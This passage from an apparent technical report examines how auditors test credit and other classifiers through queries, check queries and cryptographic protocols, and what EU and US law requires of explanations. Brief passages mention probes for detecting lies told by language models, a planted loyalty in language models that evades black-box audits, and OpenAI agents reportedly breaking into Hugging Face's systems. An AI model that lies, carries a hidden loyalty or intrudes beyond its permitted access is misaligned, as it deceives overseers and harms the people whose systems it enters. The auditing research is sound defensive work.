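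For an assurance case, the auditor can turn this into a claim with a pass mark, such as "fewer than 1 per cent of approved applicants would be refused if their income were 10 per cent higher and every dependent figure were recalculated". If the auditor tested 300 randomly chosen approved applicants and found no reversals, that would support the claim at about the 95 per cent level, by the same calculation as for the ventilator patients. The test would need no feature ranking, and would take 300 label queries if the lender's original decisions are on file.

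## Thousands of small classifiers: what an auditor can detect from outputs alone

A what-if test on 300 loan applications supports a claim about the lender only if the lender gives the auditor the same answers it gives its customers. An auditor's chance of noticing a false answer depends partly on what the lender provides along with it. Goyal and colleagues measured this on thousands of classifiers they had trained themselves. They jointly varied how much of each classifier the auditor could see, how many queries the auditor could make, and how much computing power went into analysing the responses.

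### A network trained to audit

The auditor in these experiments was a probe, a neural network trained to carry out one audit task. Goyal and colleagues built a large set of classifiers for which they knew the correct audit result. They trained the probe to predict that result from most of the classifiers' responses to queries, then tested it on classifiers not used in training. They repeated this for every combination of access, queries and computing power, measuring computing power by the probe's number of parameters.

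Combinations of queries and access with equal scores form a curve. If the same curve passes through "many queries, little access" and "few queries, more access", an auditor can trade one for the other. In a third task in the study, detecting lies told by large language models, thirty times as much data almost made up for having no access to a hidden layer. The average AUROC (the measure called AUC in the ventilator study) was 0.90 with 3,000 labelled replies and no hidden layers, and 0.92 with 100 replies and one hidden layer.

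A score measures only how well this kind of probe did, and a better method might do more with the same resources. The contour maps also use the best of 64 runs at each combination, chosen by test-set score, so small differences between combinations may be luck.

### Estimating the gap between two groups

In one task, the probe had to estimate how far apart a classifier's approval rates were for two groups:

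$$\Delta=\bigl|P(\text{approve}\mid a=1)-P(\text{approve}\mid a=0)\bigr|,$$

where $a$ marks a person's group. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 classifiers on invented data, rewarding a gap in some and penalising it in others to get a wide range. Each classifier took five numbers as input and had three hidden layers and 865 parameters in all. The probe learned from 1,155 of them and faced 253 in the final test. For each estimate it received between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group, with the classifier's responses.

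| Resource | Range | Fall in the average error |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 4 to 100 | 0.04 to 0.10, for probes with at least 10,000 parameters |
| Computing power | 500 to 200,000 parameters | 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Access | Label only, up to all hidden layers | 0.01 to 0.03 |

An error of 0.10 means the estimate is off by 10 percentage points. With 100 queries and a large probe, labels alone gave fairly accurate estimates, and deeper access added little.

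The result for queries follows from the definition of the gap, which an auditor can estimate by counting approvals in each group and subtracting one rate from the other. With $n$ queries split equally between the groups, the standard error is at most $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.5 for 4 queries, 0.1 for 100 and 0.01 for 10,000. Hidden layers might help an auditor guess how the classifier would treat people not yet tried, but the auditor can find out directly by making more queries.

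The result for computing power is less general, because subtraction doesn't need a neural network. For 100 queries, the probe in the main analysis received 5,450 numbers, including the distance between every pair of queries. The smallest network that could take them as input had 5,457 parameters, so no probe could meet the nominal budgets of 500 and 2,000 parameters. Some of the benefit of a larger probe therefore comes from the way it received the data.

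### Telling an honest answer from a substituted one

The other task used 1,500 classifiers of the same design. For each query $x$, the provider reported either the classifier's response to $x$ or its response to a different input. The substituted response always gave the opposite decision, usually with similar confidence. The probe received $x$ and the reported response and had to predict whether the response was to $x$.

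| What the auditor receives | AUROC, averaged over queries and computing power |
|---|---|
| Label | About 0.50 |
| Score as well | Rises by 0.08 |
| Last hidden layer as well | Rises by 0.06 |
| Middle hidden layer as well | Almost no change |
| First hidden layer as well | Rises by 0.05 |

With access to the label alone, the probe did no better than chance, whatever its other resources. Deeper access raised the average to about 0.69. This average includes probes trained on a single query per classifier, which stayed near chance even with full access. More queries helped up to about 100 per classifier, and larger probes rarely helped. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer is useful because it is closest to the input and still carries information that later layers have lost.

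The result for labels partly reflects the experiment's design. The classifiers learned randomly generated rules, so about half would approve any given input and half would refuse it. A single label from an unfamiliar classifier therefore carried no information about honesty. Real auditors often know roughly what to expect, since almost any lender would approve an applicant with a high income and no debts. They can also compare many answers from one provider, whereas the probe assessed each answer separately. The experiment shows that an audit based on labels needs more information than a single label provides, but it doesn't rule out all such audits.

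The figures for deeper access also need careful reading. When Goyal and colleagues chose substitutes without matching their confidence, the score alone was enough for near-perfect detection, so its value depends on how careful the provider is. In the substituted cases, the hidden-layer activity was real but came from the wrong input. Goyal and colleagues argue that inventing activity for several layers would be harder than changing a label, but they did not test a provider who tried. They also standardised the activity with statistics from all of a classifier's responses, which an auditor with only one response could not do. An auditor who held the deployed model's weights could run $x$ through the model to get the true answer, and would not need a probe.

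### Explanations computed from false answers

Every explanation made from queries depends on honest answers. For example, the lender in the first section approves only applicants with both a steady job and an existing account. If it gives the auditor scores from the other classifier in that example, every explanation will describe a lender that approves anyone with a job.

The usual quality checks would not reveal this, because they only compare the explanation with the answers received. The Shapley values would still add up to the reported score, and repeated runs would agree. Fidelity would even improve, because a linear surrogate fits the false scores better than the true ones. As Casper and colleagues note, researchers have shown that a provider can deliberately deceive an audit based on explanations. An assurance case that relies on query-based explanations therefore needs separate evidence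 that the provider answered honestly.

### Check queries with known answers

Providers have reportedly adapted to regulators' queries in practice. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report about Meta's public library of advertisements. According to Reuters, Meta tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators used to look for scams, ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found.

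A provider can hide unfairness by falsifying very few answers. If the gap between two groups is $d$ and the auditor tolerates a gap of $\varepsilon$, the provider must change at least $(d-\varepsilon)\,n_{\min}$ answers, where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smaller group in the audit. With 200 people in each group, hiding one percentage point of the gap takes two changes.

One defence is to mix in check queries whose answers the auditor already knows. Suppose an audit has $n$ queries, the provider changes $m$ of the answers, and the auditor has $k$ check queries. Let $q$ be the chance that the provider fails to recognise a check query. Then

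$$P(\text{detection})=1-\left(1-\frac{q\,m}{n}\right)^{k}.$$

Godinot and colleagues trained a classifier on the COMPAS records and found a gap of 16.4 percentage points between two racial groups. In an audit of 1,389 people, a provider would have to change 39 answers to hide half of that gap. With $q=0.8$, each check query has a chance of $0.8\times39/1389$, or about 2.2 per cent, of exposing the provider. Fifty check queries have a 68 per cent chance of exposing it, and 132 would raise that chance to 95 per cent.

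The formula treats any changed check answer as proof of manipulation, so the auditor must know what the provider normally answers, not just the correct answer. The COMPAS classifier was right only 67 per cent of the time, so an honest provider would disagree with about 16 of 50 correct labels. Godinot and colleagues suggest that auditors could get check answers from crowd workers or from the provider's public service. For a classifier that makes frequent mistakes, only the public service or decisions that real customers received would work, and only if the provider hadn't updated the model since.

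In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025), the auditor compares the classifier's answers with a labelled data set. To allow for honest mistakes, the auditor raises an alarm only if the overall error exceeds a threshold $\tau$. In an audit of 400 people, for example, hiding a 10-point gap between two groups of equal size requires changing 20 answers, which can raise the error rate by up to 5 points. The auditor will notice only if they know an honest classifier's error rate to within less than 5 points.

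The labelled data must also stay private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a provider who knows which answers the auditor would find plausible can always choose a set of answers that looks both plausible and fair. A public benchmark is therefore a poor source of check queries.

### Audits that hide the queries

Godinot and colleagues also propose a protocol that stops the provider from learning which answers the auditor will use. The auditor and provider agree on a large set of candidate inputs, and the provider labels all of them. The auditor then fetches the labels for a random subset by private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for reading an entry in a table without revealing which one.

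The auditor can select the third entry in a table with the labels 1, 0, 0, 1 by using the list 0, 0, 1, 0. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives 0, the third label. In the protocol, the auditor encrypts the selecting list, and the provider does the arithmetic without being able to read that list. Only the auditor can decrypt the result. Each retrieval took about a millisecond from a 128 KiB table, which can hold about a million yes-or-no labels. A cryptographic commitment can stop the provider from changing the table partway through the audit.

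A provider that doesn't know the subset has to hide the gap across all the candidates. It also needs a safety margin, because the gap may be larger in a random subset than overall. In the COMPAS example, Godinot and colleagues use 2,778 candidates and calculate that the provider would change 156 answers. With 50 check queries, the chance of detection rises from 68 to 90 per cent.

That increase is probably too optimistic. Their theorem gives a number of changes that is enough to pass the audit reliably, not the smallest such number. The 156 changes remove the whole gap, but the provider only needs to hide half of it. By a rough normal approximation, about 94 changes would let the provider pass four times in five, and the chance of detection would then be about 75 per cent.

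The protocol also does little when the gap or the smaller group is small. In a collection of social media posts, the smaller group made up 8 per cent and the gap was 0.8 points. With 50 check queries, the protocol raised the chance of detection from 1.5 to 2.8 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would take more than 5,000 check queries.

To support explanations, the candidate set would have to include the altered inputs as well as the real ones. An auditor planning to use KernelSHAP could generate the altered inputs in advance. A counterfactual search would be limited to the candidates, so it might miss a closer counterfactual outside the set.

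Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, describe a defence that needs neither secret labels nor cryptography. Their auditor asks for comparisons between members of different groups. Instead of trusting one answer, the auditor asks about many similar cases and takes the most common answer. If the provider falsifies each answer with probability at most $p$, and a similar case has a different true answer with probability at most $\rho$, then each answer is misleading with probability at most

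$$\beta=p+\rho-p\rho.$$

To get all of $N$ answers right with probability at least $1-\delta/2$, the auditor repeats each question

$$R=\left\lceil\frac{2}{(1-2\beta)^2}\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}\right\rceil$$

times. For 100 answers with $\delta=0.05$ and $\rho=0.05$, this comes to 62 repetitions if the provider falsifies a fifth of its answers, and 847 if it falsifies two fifths. The method requires $\beta$ to be below one half. Ajarra and Basu say that this follows from their conditions on $p$ and $\rho$, but it doesn't, since values of 0.4 for both give a $\beta$ of 0.64. The larger weakness is the assumption that the provider falsifies answers only some of the time. If it falsifies every answer about a certain kind of applicant, asking about similar applicants will only confirm the false answer.

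### Is query access enough?

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why query access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, besides the fact that no finite number of queries can rule out every failure. Auditors have to guess which inputs to try, so they tend to miss failures with unusual triggers. They cannot examine parts of a system separately, such as a filter that screens a model's outputs. Explanations made from queries often fail to identify what caused a decision. Access to gradients lets an auditor search for failures directly, and access to a model's internal activity can provide evidence that a failure is absent.

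Their example is a chatbot that might adapt its answers to a user's politics. An auditor using queries can only collect conversations in which this does not happen. If the network's internal activity did not differ at all between conservative and liberal users, that would be stronger evidence that the chatbot was not adapting to their politics.

Cen and Alur defend query access as a minimum because it protects trade secrets, the same test works on models of different designs, and repeating the test takes few resources. Cen also co-authored the small-classifier experiment, which gives each side some support.

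The outputs already contained nearly everything the auditor needed to assess the gap between groups, and seeing the hidden layers helped much less than making more queries. The stroke study is consistent with this, since access to the weights barely improved the descriptions of two sound networks. Deeper access was decisive for detecting substituted answers, but the largest single gain came from the score, which a provider can release without giving access to the model's internals. Both Casper and colleagues and Cen and Alur count a language model's output probabilities as grey-box access, so part of their disagreement is about what counts as query access.

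The experiment did not cover rare failures that nobody suspects, which are the strongest argument for deeper access. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) provides some evidence on such failures. Its query-based methods never detected a loyalty planted in language models unless the auditor knew whom the models favoured.

Access to internals has limits too. In the lie-detection task, probes with full access and the most data had an average AUROC of 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 on other kinds. For one kind of lie, access to the hidden layers made detection worse. In the hospital-tag experiments described earlier, methods with full access to a network often highlighted the tag whether or not the network relied on it.

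Deeper access does not always include query access. Goyal and colleagues describe a 2026 investigation conducted after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, but they could not query the main model involved and could address only seven agreed questions.

Casper and colleagues suggest ways to give auditors access to a model without releasing it. A provider could run the auditor's programs on its own servers and return only the results, or let auditors work on site under confidentiality agreements, as nuclear inspectors do. The auditor would still have to check that the model they examine is the one that decides real cases, for example by running past applications through it and comparing the results with the decisions that customers received.

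## A refused phone contract: what the law makes a provider explain

A person refused by a credit-scoring company has only one input, their own, and one output, which is far less information than the auditors described so far have. European data protection law lets them ask the company for an explanation, and the Court of Justice of the EU set out what that explanation must contain in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

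### How the case reached the Court

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the judgment calls CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment from Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B). CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered D&B to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", a phrase from Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

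D&B challenged the order, arguing that trade secrecy protected everything it had not already told CK. It had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that this did not explain how D&B had reached the score. The ruling became final, but D&B told CK nothing more. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that she already had enough information.

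CK took the council to Vienna's Administrative Court, which asked an expert what D&B would have to disclose. The expert said it would have to give CK her data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. D&B would also have to list the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

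The court had good reason to want a check. The score that D&B gave CK indicated very good credit, but the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. Even a perfect explanation of that score would not have explained the refusal.

In February 2022 the Vienna court referred six questions to the Court of Justice. It asked what the explanation must contain, whether it must let the person contest the decision and check that the explanation is true, and what happens if it would reveal trade secrets or other people's data. It also asked whether an Austrian law that generally excluded trade secrets from the right of access was compatible with the GDPR.

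### What the Court required

Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the GDPR gives a right to an explanation. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) notes that the text mentions one explicitly only in a recital, part of the preamble. Wachter and Mittelstadt, who helped introduce counterfactual explanations, had argued in 2017, together with Luciano Floridi, that no such right existed.

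The Court held that a person subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects can require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The GDPR also lets people contest many such decisions, and the Court reasoned that they cannot do so effectively without understanding why the decisions were made.

For the same reason, the Court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. It also held that a complicated system does not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result. Such a statement is close to a counterfactual, but the Court named no technique and left the decision to the Vienna court.

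The Court also said that if D&B had produced a different assessment for the operator, CK was entitled to see it, and D&B had to explain how it reached that assessment and why it differed from the one she had received.

### Who weighs a claim of trade secrecy

A company that considers part of the explanation a trade secret must give that part to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled out the Austrian law because a member state cannot fix the result of that weighing in advance. The weighing also may not end with the person receiving no information.

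Jean Richard de la Tour, the Advocate General who advised the Court of Justice of the EU on the case, expected few real conflicts between the right to an explanation and trade secrecy, since the right does not extend to the algorithm. He also thought the person must be able to verify the explanation, a requirement the Court's ruling does not repeat. The Vienna court had asked whether an authority holding the secret material could check the explanation's accuracy itself. The Court addressed only how to weigh the competing interests, so an authority could read the formula and rule on secrecy without running CK's data through it.

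### Three explanations of one refusal

An invented example shows which kind of explanation would meet the Court's standard. A company scores phone customers with

$$S=80-10L-15m-10Lm,$$

where $L$ is the number of bills paid late in the past two years, and $m$ is 1 for anyone who has moved home in that time and 0 for everyone else. The operator accepts scores of 60 or more. Anna paid two bills late and moved 14 months ago, so her score is 25.

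| Late bills | Moved recently | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 25 | Refuse |
| 1 | Yes | 45 | Refuse |
| 0 | Yes | 65 | Accept |
| 2 | No | 60 | Accept |
| 3 | No | 50 | Refuse |

**Feature attribution.** Anna scores 55 points lower than someone who has no late bills and has not moved. Her Shapley values are −30 for the late bills and −25 for the move. The operator would have accepted her if either fact had been absent, but adding back the 30 or the 25 points gives her only 55 or 50, so she will probably conclude that neither fact alone made the difference. The company could also tell her, fairly accurately, that it gave the two facts roughly equal weight, which is much like what D&B told CK.

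The company could instead give a counterfactual explanation, such as "We would have accepted you if you had not moved in the past two years." Anna could then see which objections are worth making. If the company has the wrong moving date, correcting it will get her the contract. A second counterfactual, about paying both bills on time, would show her that the bills matter too. Neither would reveal the number of points for each factor, so the company would have less reason to claim a trade secret.

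A counterfactual is less reliable as advice about the future. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, describe a 32-year-old whose bank tells her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She may spend two years saving, assuming that a larger balance would also be accepted and that her age will not matter, but the counterfactual guarantees neither. They propose adding a card that states which other changes would leave the advice valid. Anna's card would state that waiting another ten months will not help if she pays a third bill late while the first two are still on file, because her score would then be 50.

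The company could also describe the procedure: "Everyone starts with 80 points. You lose 10 points for each late bill, or 20 if you have moved in the past two years, and 15 for the move itself. You needed 60 points and had 25." This is the best of the three explanations, because Anna can work out every counterfactual from it. It does put the formula into words, and the Court objected to complex formulas, but this one is simple.

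Such a description is possible only because the scoring rule is so short. For a large neural network, the company would have to describe a surrogate, which is not the procedure it "actually applied", or describe the system in general terms. The Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), told the financial services industry in a notice two weeks after the judgment that a general description would probably not suffice and that the answer must address the person's own case. It added that it would apply the judgment immediately and could fine companies that failed to comply.

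For an opaque classifier, then, the strongest candidate explanation is one or more counterfactuals tested on the deployed model, with the data used and a short account of how the score led to the decision. An attribution could be added, but it would be a poor replacement for these.

### What one explanation leaves out about everyone else

Suppose the company also takes 30 points from anyone over 70. Anna is 24, so her attribution and counterfactuals would be unchanged, and a description limited to her own case could leave the rule out. A thousand accurate letters to other customers might not reveal it if all those customers were 70 or younger. People who were accepted have little reason to ask for an explanation, and no letter records whether the customer would have paid. A collection of such letters therefore cannot establish how often the classifier is wrong or whether it treats groups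 fairly.

The list of other people's scores that the Vienna expert proposed would have been broader evidence, since it would show how the same rule treated many customers. If a company objects that such material contains other people's personal data, it must first submit the material to the authority or court, as with trade secrets. The GDPR separately gives data protection authorities the power to obtain all the information they need for their work, so they are much better placed than a refused customer to gather evidence about the whole classifier.

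### The AI Act's two duties

The EU's AI Act calls the company that develops a system the "provider" and the organisation that uses it the "deployer". In CK's case, these would be D&B and the phone operator. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* lets a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, it can apply when a member of staff makes the final decision. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that Annex III includes assessing people's creditworthiness.

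A phone operator that receives only a score cannot explain much. Article 13, as adopted in 2024, is meant to help by requiring high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret and use their output properly. The instructions must report the system's accuracy and, where applicable, describe what it can do to help explain its output.

Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 13 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Article 86 was not postponed, so it appears to have applied since August. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk were postponed, so a deployer could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain until those rules apply. If that argument fails, deployers will owe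 explanations for 16 months before developers have to give them the information they need.

The delay may last longer for existing systems. The amended Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if the design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that keeps its current scoring system could therefore remain outside both articles for years, though its GDPR duties would continue.

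### Specific reasons in the United States

American law requires less detail about how a decision was made but is stricter about naming the right factors. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) summarised this duty in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and a lender cannot just say that the applicant's score was too low. Nor can it omit a principal reason, even one that seems irrelevant, such as the age of the applicant's car. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

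If a lender used Anna's scoring rule for loans, its notice could list late bills and a recent move. A feature attribution suits this task better than it suits the European one, but it still has to be chosen with care. Conditional Shapley values could list a factor that the lender never scored. The choice of baseline can also change which reason comes first. Compared with someone who has one late bill and has not moved, Anna's Shapley values are −15 for the late bills and −30 for the move, which reverses their order.

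In its 2022 circular, the CFPB stated that lenders using complex algorithms have the same duty as other lenders. It warned in a footnote that explanations computed after the decision only approximate the model, and that lenders "must still be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations". The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the circular as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with a 2023 circular on the same notices. Lenders still have to give accurate reasons, because withdrawing guidance does not repeal the Act or Regulation B, but the CFPB's explicit statement about validating approximations is no longer in effect.

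### Does any of these rules require a fidelity test?

None of them sets a measure of fidelity, a minimum value or a procedure for testing it.

| Rule | Who must explain, and to whom | What it requires on accuracy | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The company responsible for the automated decision, to the person | The procedure "actually applied" | In force |
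| AI Act, Article 13 | The developer, to the deployer | Accuracy figures for the system, not for its explanations | Applies from December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer, to the person | A "clear and meaningful" explanation | Apparently in force, but open to dispute |
| Regulation B | The lender, to the applicant | The factors actually scored | In force, without the CFPB's guidance on algorithms |

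The GDPR and Regulation B prohibit false explanations, so a company that relies on a surrogate or an attribution without checking it risks breaking the law. But the duty applies to each explanation the company sends, and high average fidelity would not excuse a wrong letter to Anna. An assurance case therefore cannot treat compliance with these rules as evidence of fidelity and needs the test results themselves.

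## A lender explains its own refusals: checking explanations by queries and by proof

Because none of these laws sets a fidelity test, a refused applicant usually has to rely on an explanation from the company that refused them. A lender that keeps its model secret and sends an explanation with every refusal wants to avoid being sued, while the applicant may be looking for grounds to sue. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* that when interests conflict like this, the explanations are too ambiguous to contest, even if the lender computes them honestly.

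### Four choices that favour the lender

Their argument starts from the claim that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. A lender can therefore try several explanation methods and send whichever result is least awkward. Bordt and colleagues identify four choices that affect the explanation:

| The lender's choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Explanation method | For one person in an income data set, SHAP gave age a large share, while a measure based on DiCE counterfactuals put capital gains first |
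| The method's settings, and which of its answers to send | In German credit data, each person had more than 100 different counterfactuals |
| The model | For a typical person in the credit data, fewer than half the counterfactuals for boosted trees also worked for a logistic regression of similar accuracy |
| Reference data | In an invented example, comparing a person with their own group instead of everyone moved almost all the credit from one feature to another |

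Suppose the lender's model relies partly on postcode, which may stand in for ethnicity. If one counterfactual changes the applicant's postcode and another changes only their debts, the lender will prefer to send the second, which the applicant can't refute because it is true.

These examples show more than one weakness. The 100 counterfactuals are all true of one model, so the lender can mislead only by leaving some out. When two models have different counterfactuals, both sets can be correct, and the ambiguity comes from the lender's choice of which model to build. Attributions are easier to manipulate, since changing the method or reference data can reorder the features for the same model and person.

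An examiner needs query access to check that an explanation has anything to do with the model. But Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with query access should ignore the explanations and test the decisions directly, for example by comparing approval rates between groups. Even with the source code and training data, an examiner could confirm only that the lender had run its chosen explanation method properly, not that it had chosen the right one. Bordt and colleagues still see a use for explanations in debugging, scientific discovery and wherever everyone involved shares a goal, as when a company develops a diagnostic tool with the doctors who will use it.

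### Pooling the letters

Refused applicants can't query the classifier, but they could pool their letters and look for contradictions. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, worked out how many records this would take. They treat an explanation for applicant $x$ as a region $R_x$ around the applicant and a simple rule $g_x$ that should match the classifier $f$ inside it. LIME and Anchors roughly fit this description. Anchors finds a box of feature values in which nearly everyone gets the same decision, such as "debts above £15,000 and less than two years in the job". SHAP letters can't be checked in this way, because SHAP scores come with neither a region nor a rule.

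For a randomly chosen applicant $x'$, the two quantities that matter are

$$L(x)=P\bigl[g_x(x')\neq f(x')\mid x'\in R_x\bigr],\qquad \lambda=\min_x P\bigl[x'\in R_x\bigr].$$

$L(x)$ is the explanation's error rate inside its own region. The auditor counts an explanation as bad if this rate reaches a threshold $\gamma$, and tries to estimate the share of explanations that are bad. The locality $\lambda$ is the share of all applicants who fall inside the smallest region. If $\lambda$ is one in a thousand, an auditor needs about 30,000 records to get, on average, 30 people in that region.

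Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved limits in both directions. Let $\epsilon_1$ be the error the auditor will accept in the threshold, as a proportion of $\gamma$, let $\epsilon_2$ be the error they will accept in the share of bad explanations, and let $\epsilon$ be the larger of the two. For every auditing method there is a classifier and a set of explanations that will defeat it at least a third of the time if the number of records is no more than

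$$\frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\epsilon}},$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. In the other direction, one method has a high probability of giving an accurate estimate with a number of records on the order of

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon_2^2}+\frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\epsilon_1^2},$$

ignoring logarithms. With $\lambda=0.001$ and both $\gamma$ and $\epsilon_1$ at 0.1, the second term is ten million. Both limits grow roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$, so halving the size of the regions about doubles the number of records.

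Regions usually get smaller as the number of features grows. If a range on one feature covers half of all applicants, adding a similar range on a second, independent feature leaves a quarter. With 20 such features, about one applicant in a million remains. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also give a geometric example, in which the data lie on three concentric spheres and the middle sphere gets the opposite decision from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation of a ball-shaped region either errs on at least a sixth of the cases in it or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the data, where $d$ is the number of features. For 20 features, that is about one case in 1.2 billion.

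The spheres are a deliberately hard case. If the lender's model were linear, one explanation could hold for every applicant, and $\lambda$ would be 1. The lower limit likewise proves only that each auditing method fails on some explanations. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg think Anchors explanations can be audited for tabular data with few features.

In another respect their setting is easier than the applicants' position, because it assumes a random sample of all decisions with their explanations, whereas this lender explains only refusals. A pool of refusals could expose a rule that wrongly predicts approval, but not one that wrongly predicts refusal, because nobody in the pool was approved.

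An auditor with query access can query points inside the relevant region directly instead of waiting for applicants who fall in it, although some of those points may not resemble real people. The certified boxes in the section on the ventilator model rely on such queries. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's result is therefore a strong argument against relying on groups of customers to check explanations, but a much weaker one against audits with chosen queries.

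### How truthful explanations can shorten an audit

In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) found that explanations can save an auditor a lot of work. Their auditor chooses the queries, knows what type of model the lender uses, and gets a truthful explanation with each decision. The auditor checks only whether a particular feature can ever change a decision.

Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of applications that differ only in that feature. If 1 per cent of such pairs would get different decisions, finding one with 95 per cent probability takes about 300 pairs, or 600 queries. Explanations reduce the number by very different amounts:

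| Model and explanation | Worst case | In experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model, nearest counterfactual | 1 query | Not tested |
| Linear model, anchor | No real saving over labels alone | Less than half as many queries on an income data set |
| Decision tree, path taken through the tree | Proportional to the number of nodes in the tree | 2 to 54 queries on average, against 9 to 905 with random pairs |

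The experimental figures probably overstate somewhat how much explanations help. For anchors, the researchers used simulated boxes of a fixed size around each query. For trees, they ended the audit as soon as the feature appeared on a path, even though a tree can test a feature and reach the same decision on both branches. The search with random pairs had to continue until a decision changed.

The one-query result for linear models follows from geometry. Suppose our lender uses two inputs, the applicant's debts in tens of thousands of pounds and a risk score for their postcode. An applicant at $(2,1)$, with debts of £20,000 and a postcode score of 1, is refused. The nearest counterfactual is $(1.2,1)$, so the lender would have approved the same person with debts of £12,000. A linear model separates approvals from refusals with a straight line, and the shortest route from a point to a line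 meets it at a right angle. That is the direction of the model's weights, so

$$(2,1)-(1.2,1)=(0.8,0)\ \propto\ (w_1,w_2).$$

The postcode's weight $w_2$ is therefore zero, for this applicant and every other. If the lender had instead refused anyone whose $2x_1+x_2$ exceeded 3, the nearest counterfactual would have been $(1.2,0.6)$, and the change in $x_2$ would have shown that postcode counted.

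This works only if "nearest" means ordinary straight-line distance. If the distance instead adds up the changes in each feature, as Wachter and colleagues' does, the nearest counterfactual for that second lender is $(1,1)$, which leaves the postcode unchanged even though the postcode has weight. A lender that can choose the distance can therefore hide the postcode without lying, which is the ambiguity that Bordt and colleagues describe. The auditor should agree on the distance with the lender before the audit starts.

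Even this evasive answer is useful, because it shows the auditor where the boundary is. The auditor can submit an application with debts of £10,100 and a postcode score of 1, which the second lender refuses, and then the same application with a postcode score of 0, which it approves. These two queries show that postcode can decide a case. So Bordt and colleagues are right that an auditor should test decisions directly, but they go too far in calling the lender's explanations useless once queries are possible, because a true counterfactual can show the auditor where to test.

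### If the lender may be lying

Much of the saving disappears if the explanations may be false. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri suggest that a trusted third party could hold the model and answer the queries, so that the lender can't use a different model to answer them all.

A lender might instead give true decisions and false explanations, perhaps because the auditor already knows some of the decisions. Some false counterfactuals are easy to expose. If the second lender claims it would have approved $(1.2,1)$, the auditor can submit that input and will get a refusal.

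Checking that a counterfactual is the nearest one is harder. Suppose the lender gives $(1,1)$ as the nearest by straight-line distance. Closer approved points exist, but they fill only about 2 per cent of the disc centred on the applicant with $(1,1)$ on its edge. About 150 random queries inside the disc would have a 95 per cent chance of finding one. With 20 features and the same distances to the boundary and to the claimed counterfactual, the closer points would fill about four billionths of the corresponding ball, and random search would be impractical.

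Checking anchors takes more queries than testing without them. Confirming an anchor's stated accuracy to within 1 percentage point takes about 18,400 queries under the bound that Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri use, compared with 600 for the random pairs. They recommend testing without anchors when the lender is likely to lie.

### Copying the model

A competitor can also use the letter that helps the auditor. In the linear example, the direction $(0.8,0)$ and the point $(1.2,1)$ determine the whole boundary, so a competitor can tell that the lender refuses anyone with debts above £12,000. One truthful nearest counterfactual is enough to reproduce every decision of a linear classifier, however many features it has. The counterfactual does not reveal the scale of the scores, which would matter if the lender also used them to set interest rates.

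More complicated models take more letters to copy. *Private Counterfactual Retrieval* (2024) cites several studies of copying models through counterfactuals, and *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, lists work on both linear and other models. A provider may therefore have a good reason to be reluctant to explain. Each answer rules out many possible models, which helps both an auditor and someone trying to copy the model. An auditor interested in one feature can stop early, but may already have learned much of what the lender wanted to keep secret.

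### Committing to one model

A lender that keeps its model secret could also use one model to decide and another to explain, or pass an audit and then replace the model without telling anyone. ExpProof, the system that Yadav, Laufer and colleagues published in 2025, prevents this with two cryptographic tools while keeping the model's weights secret.

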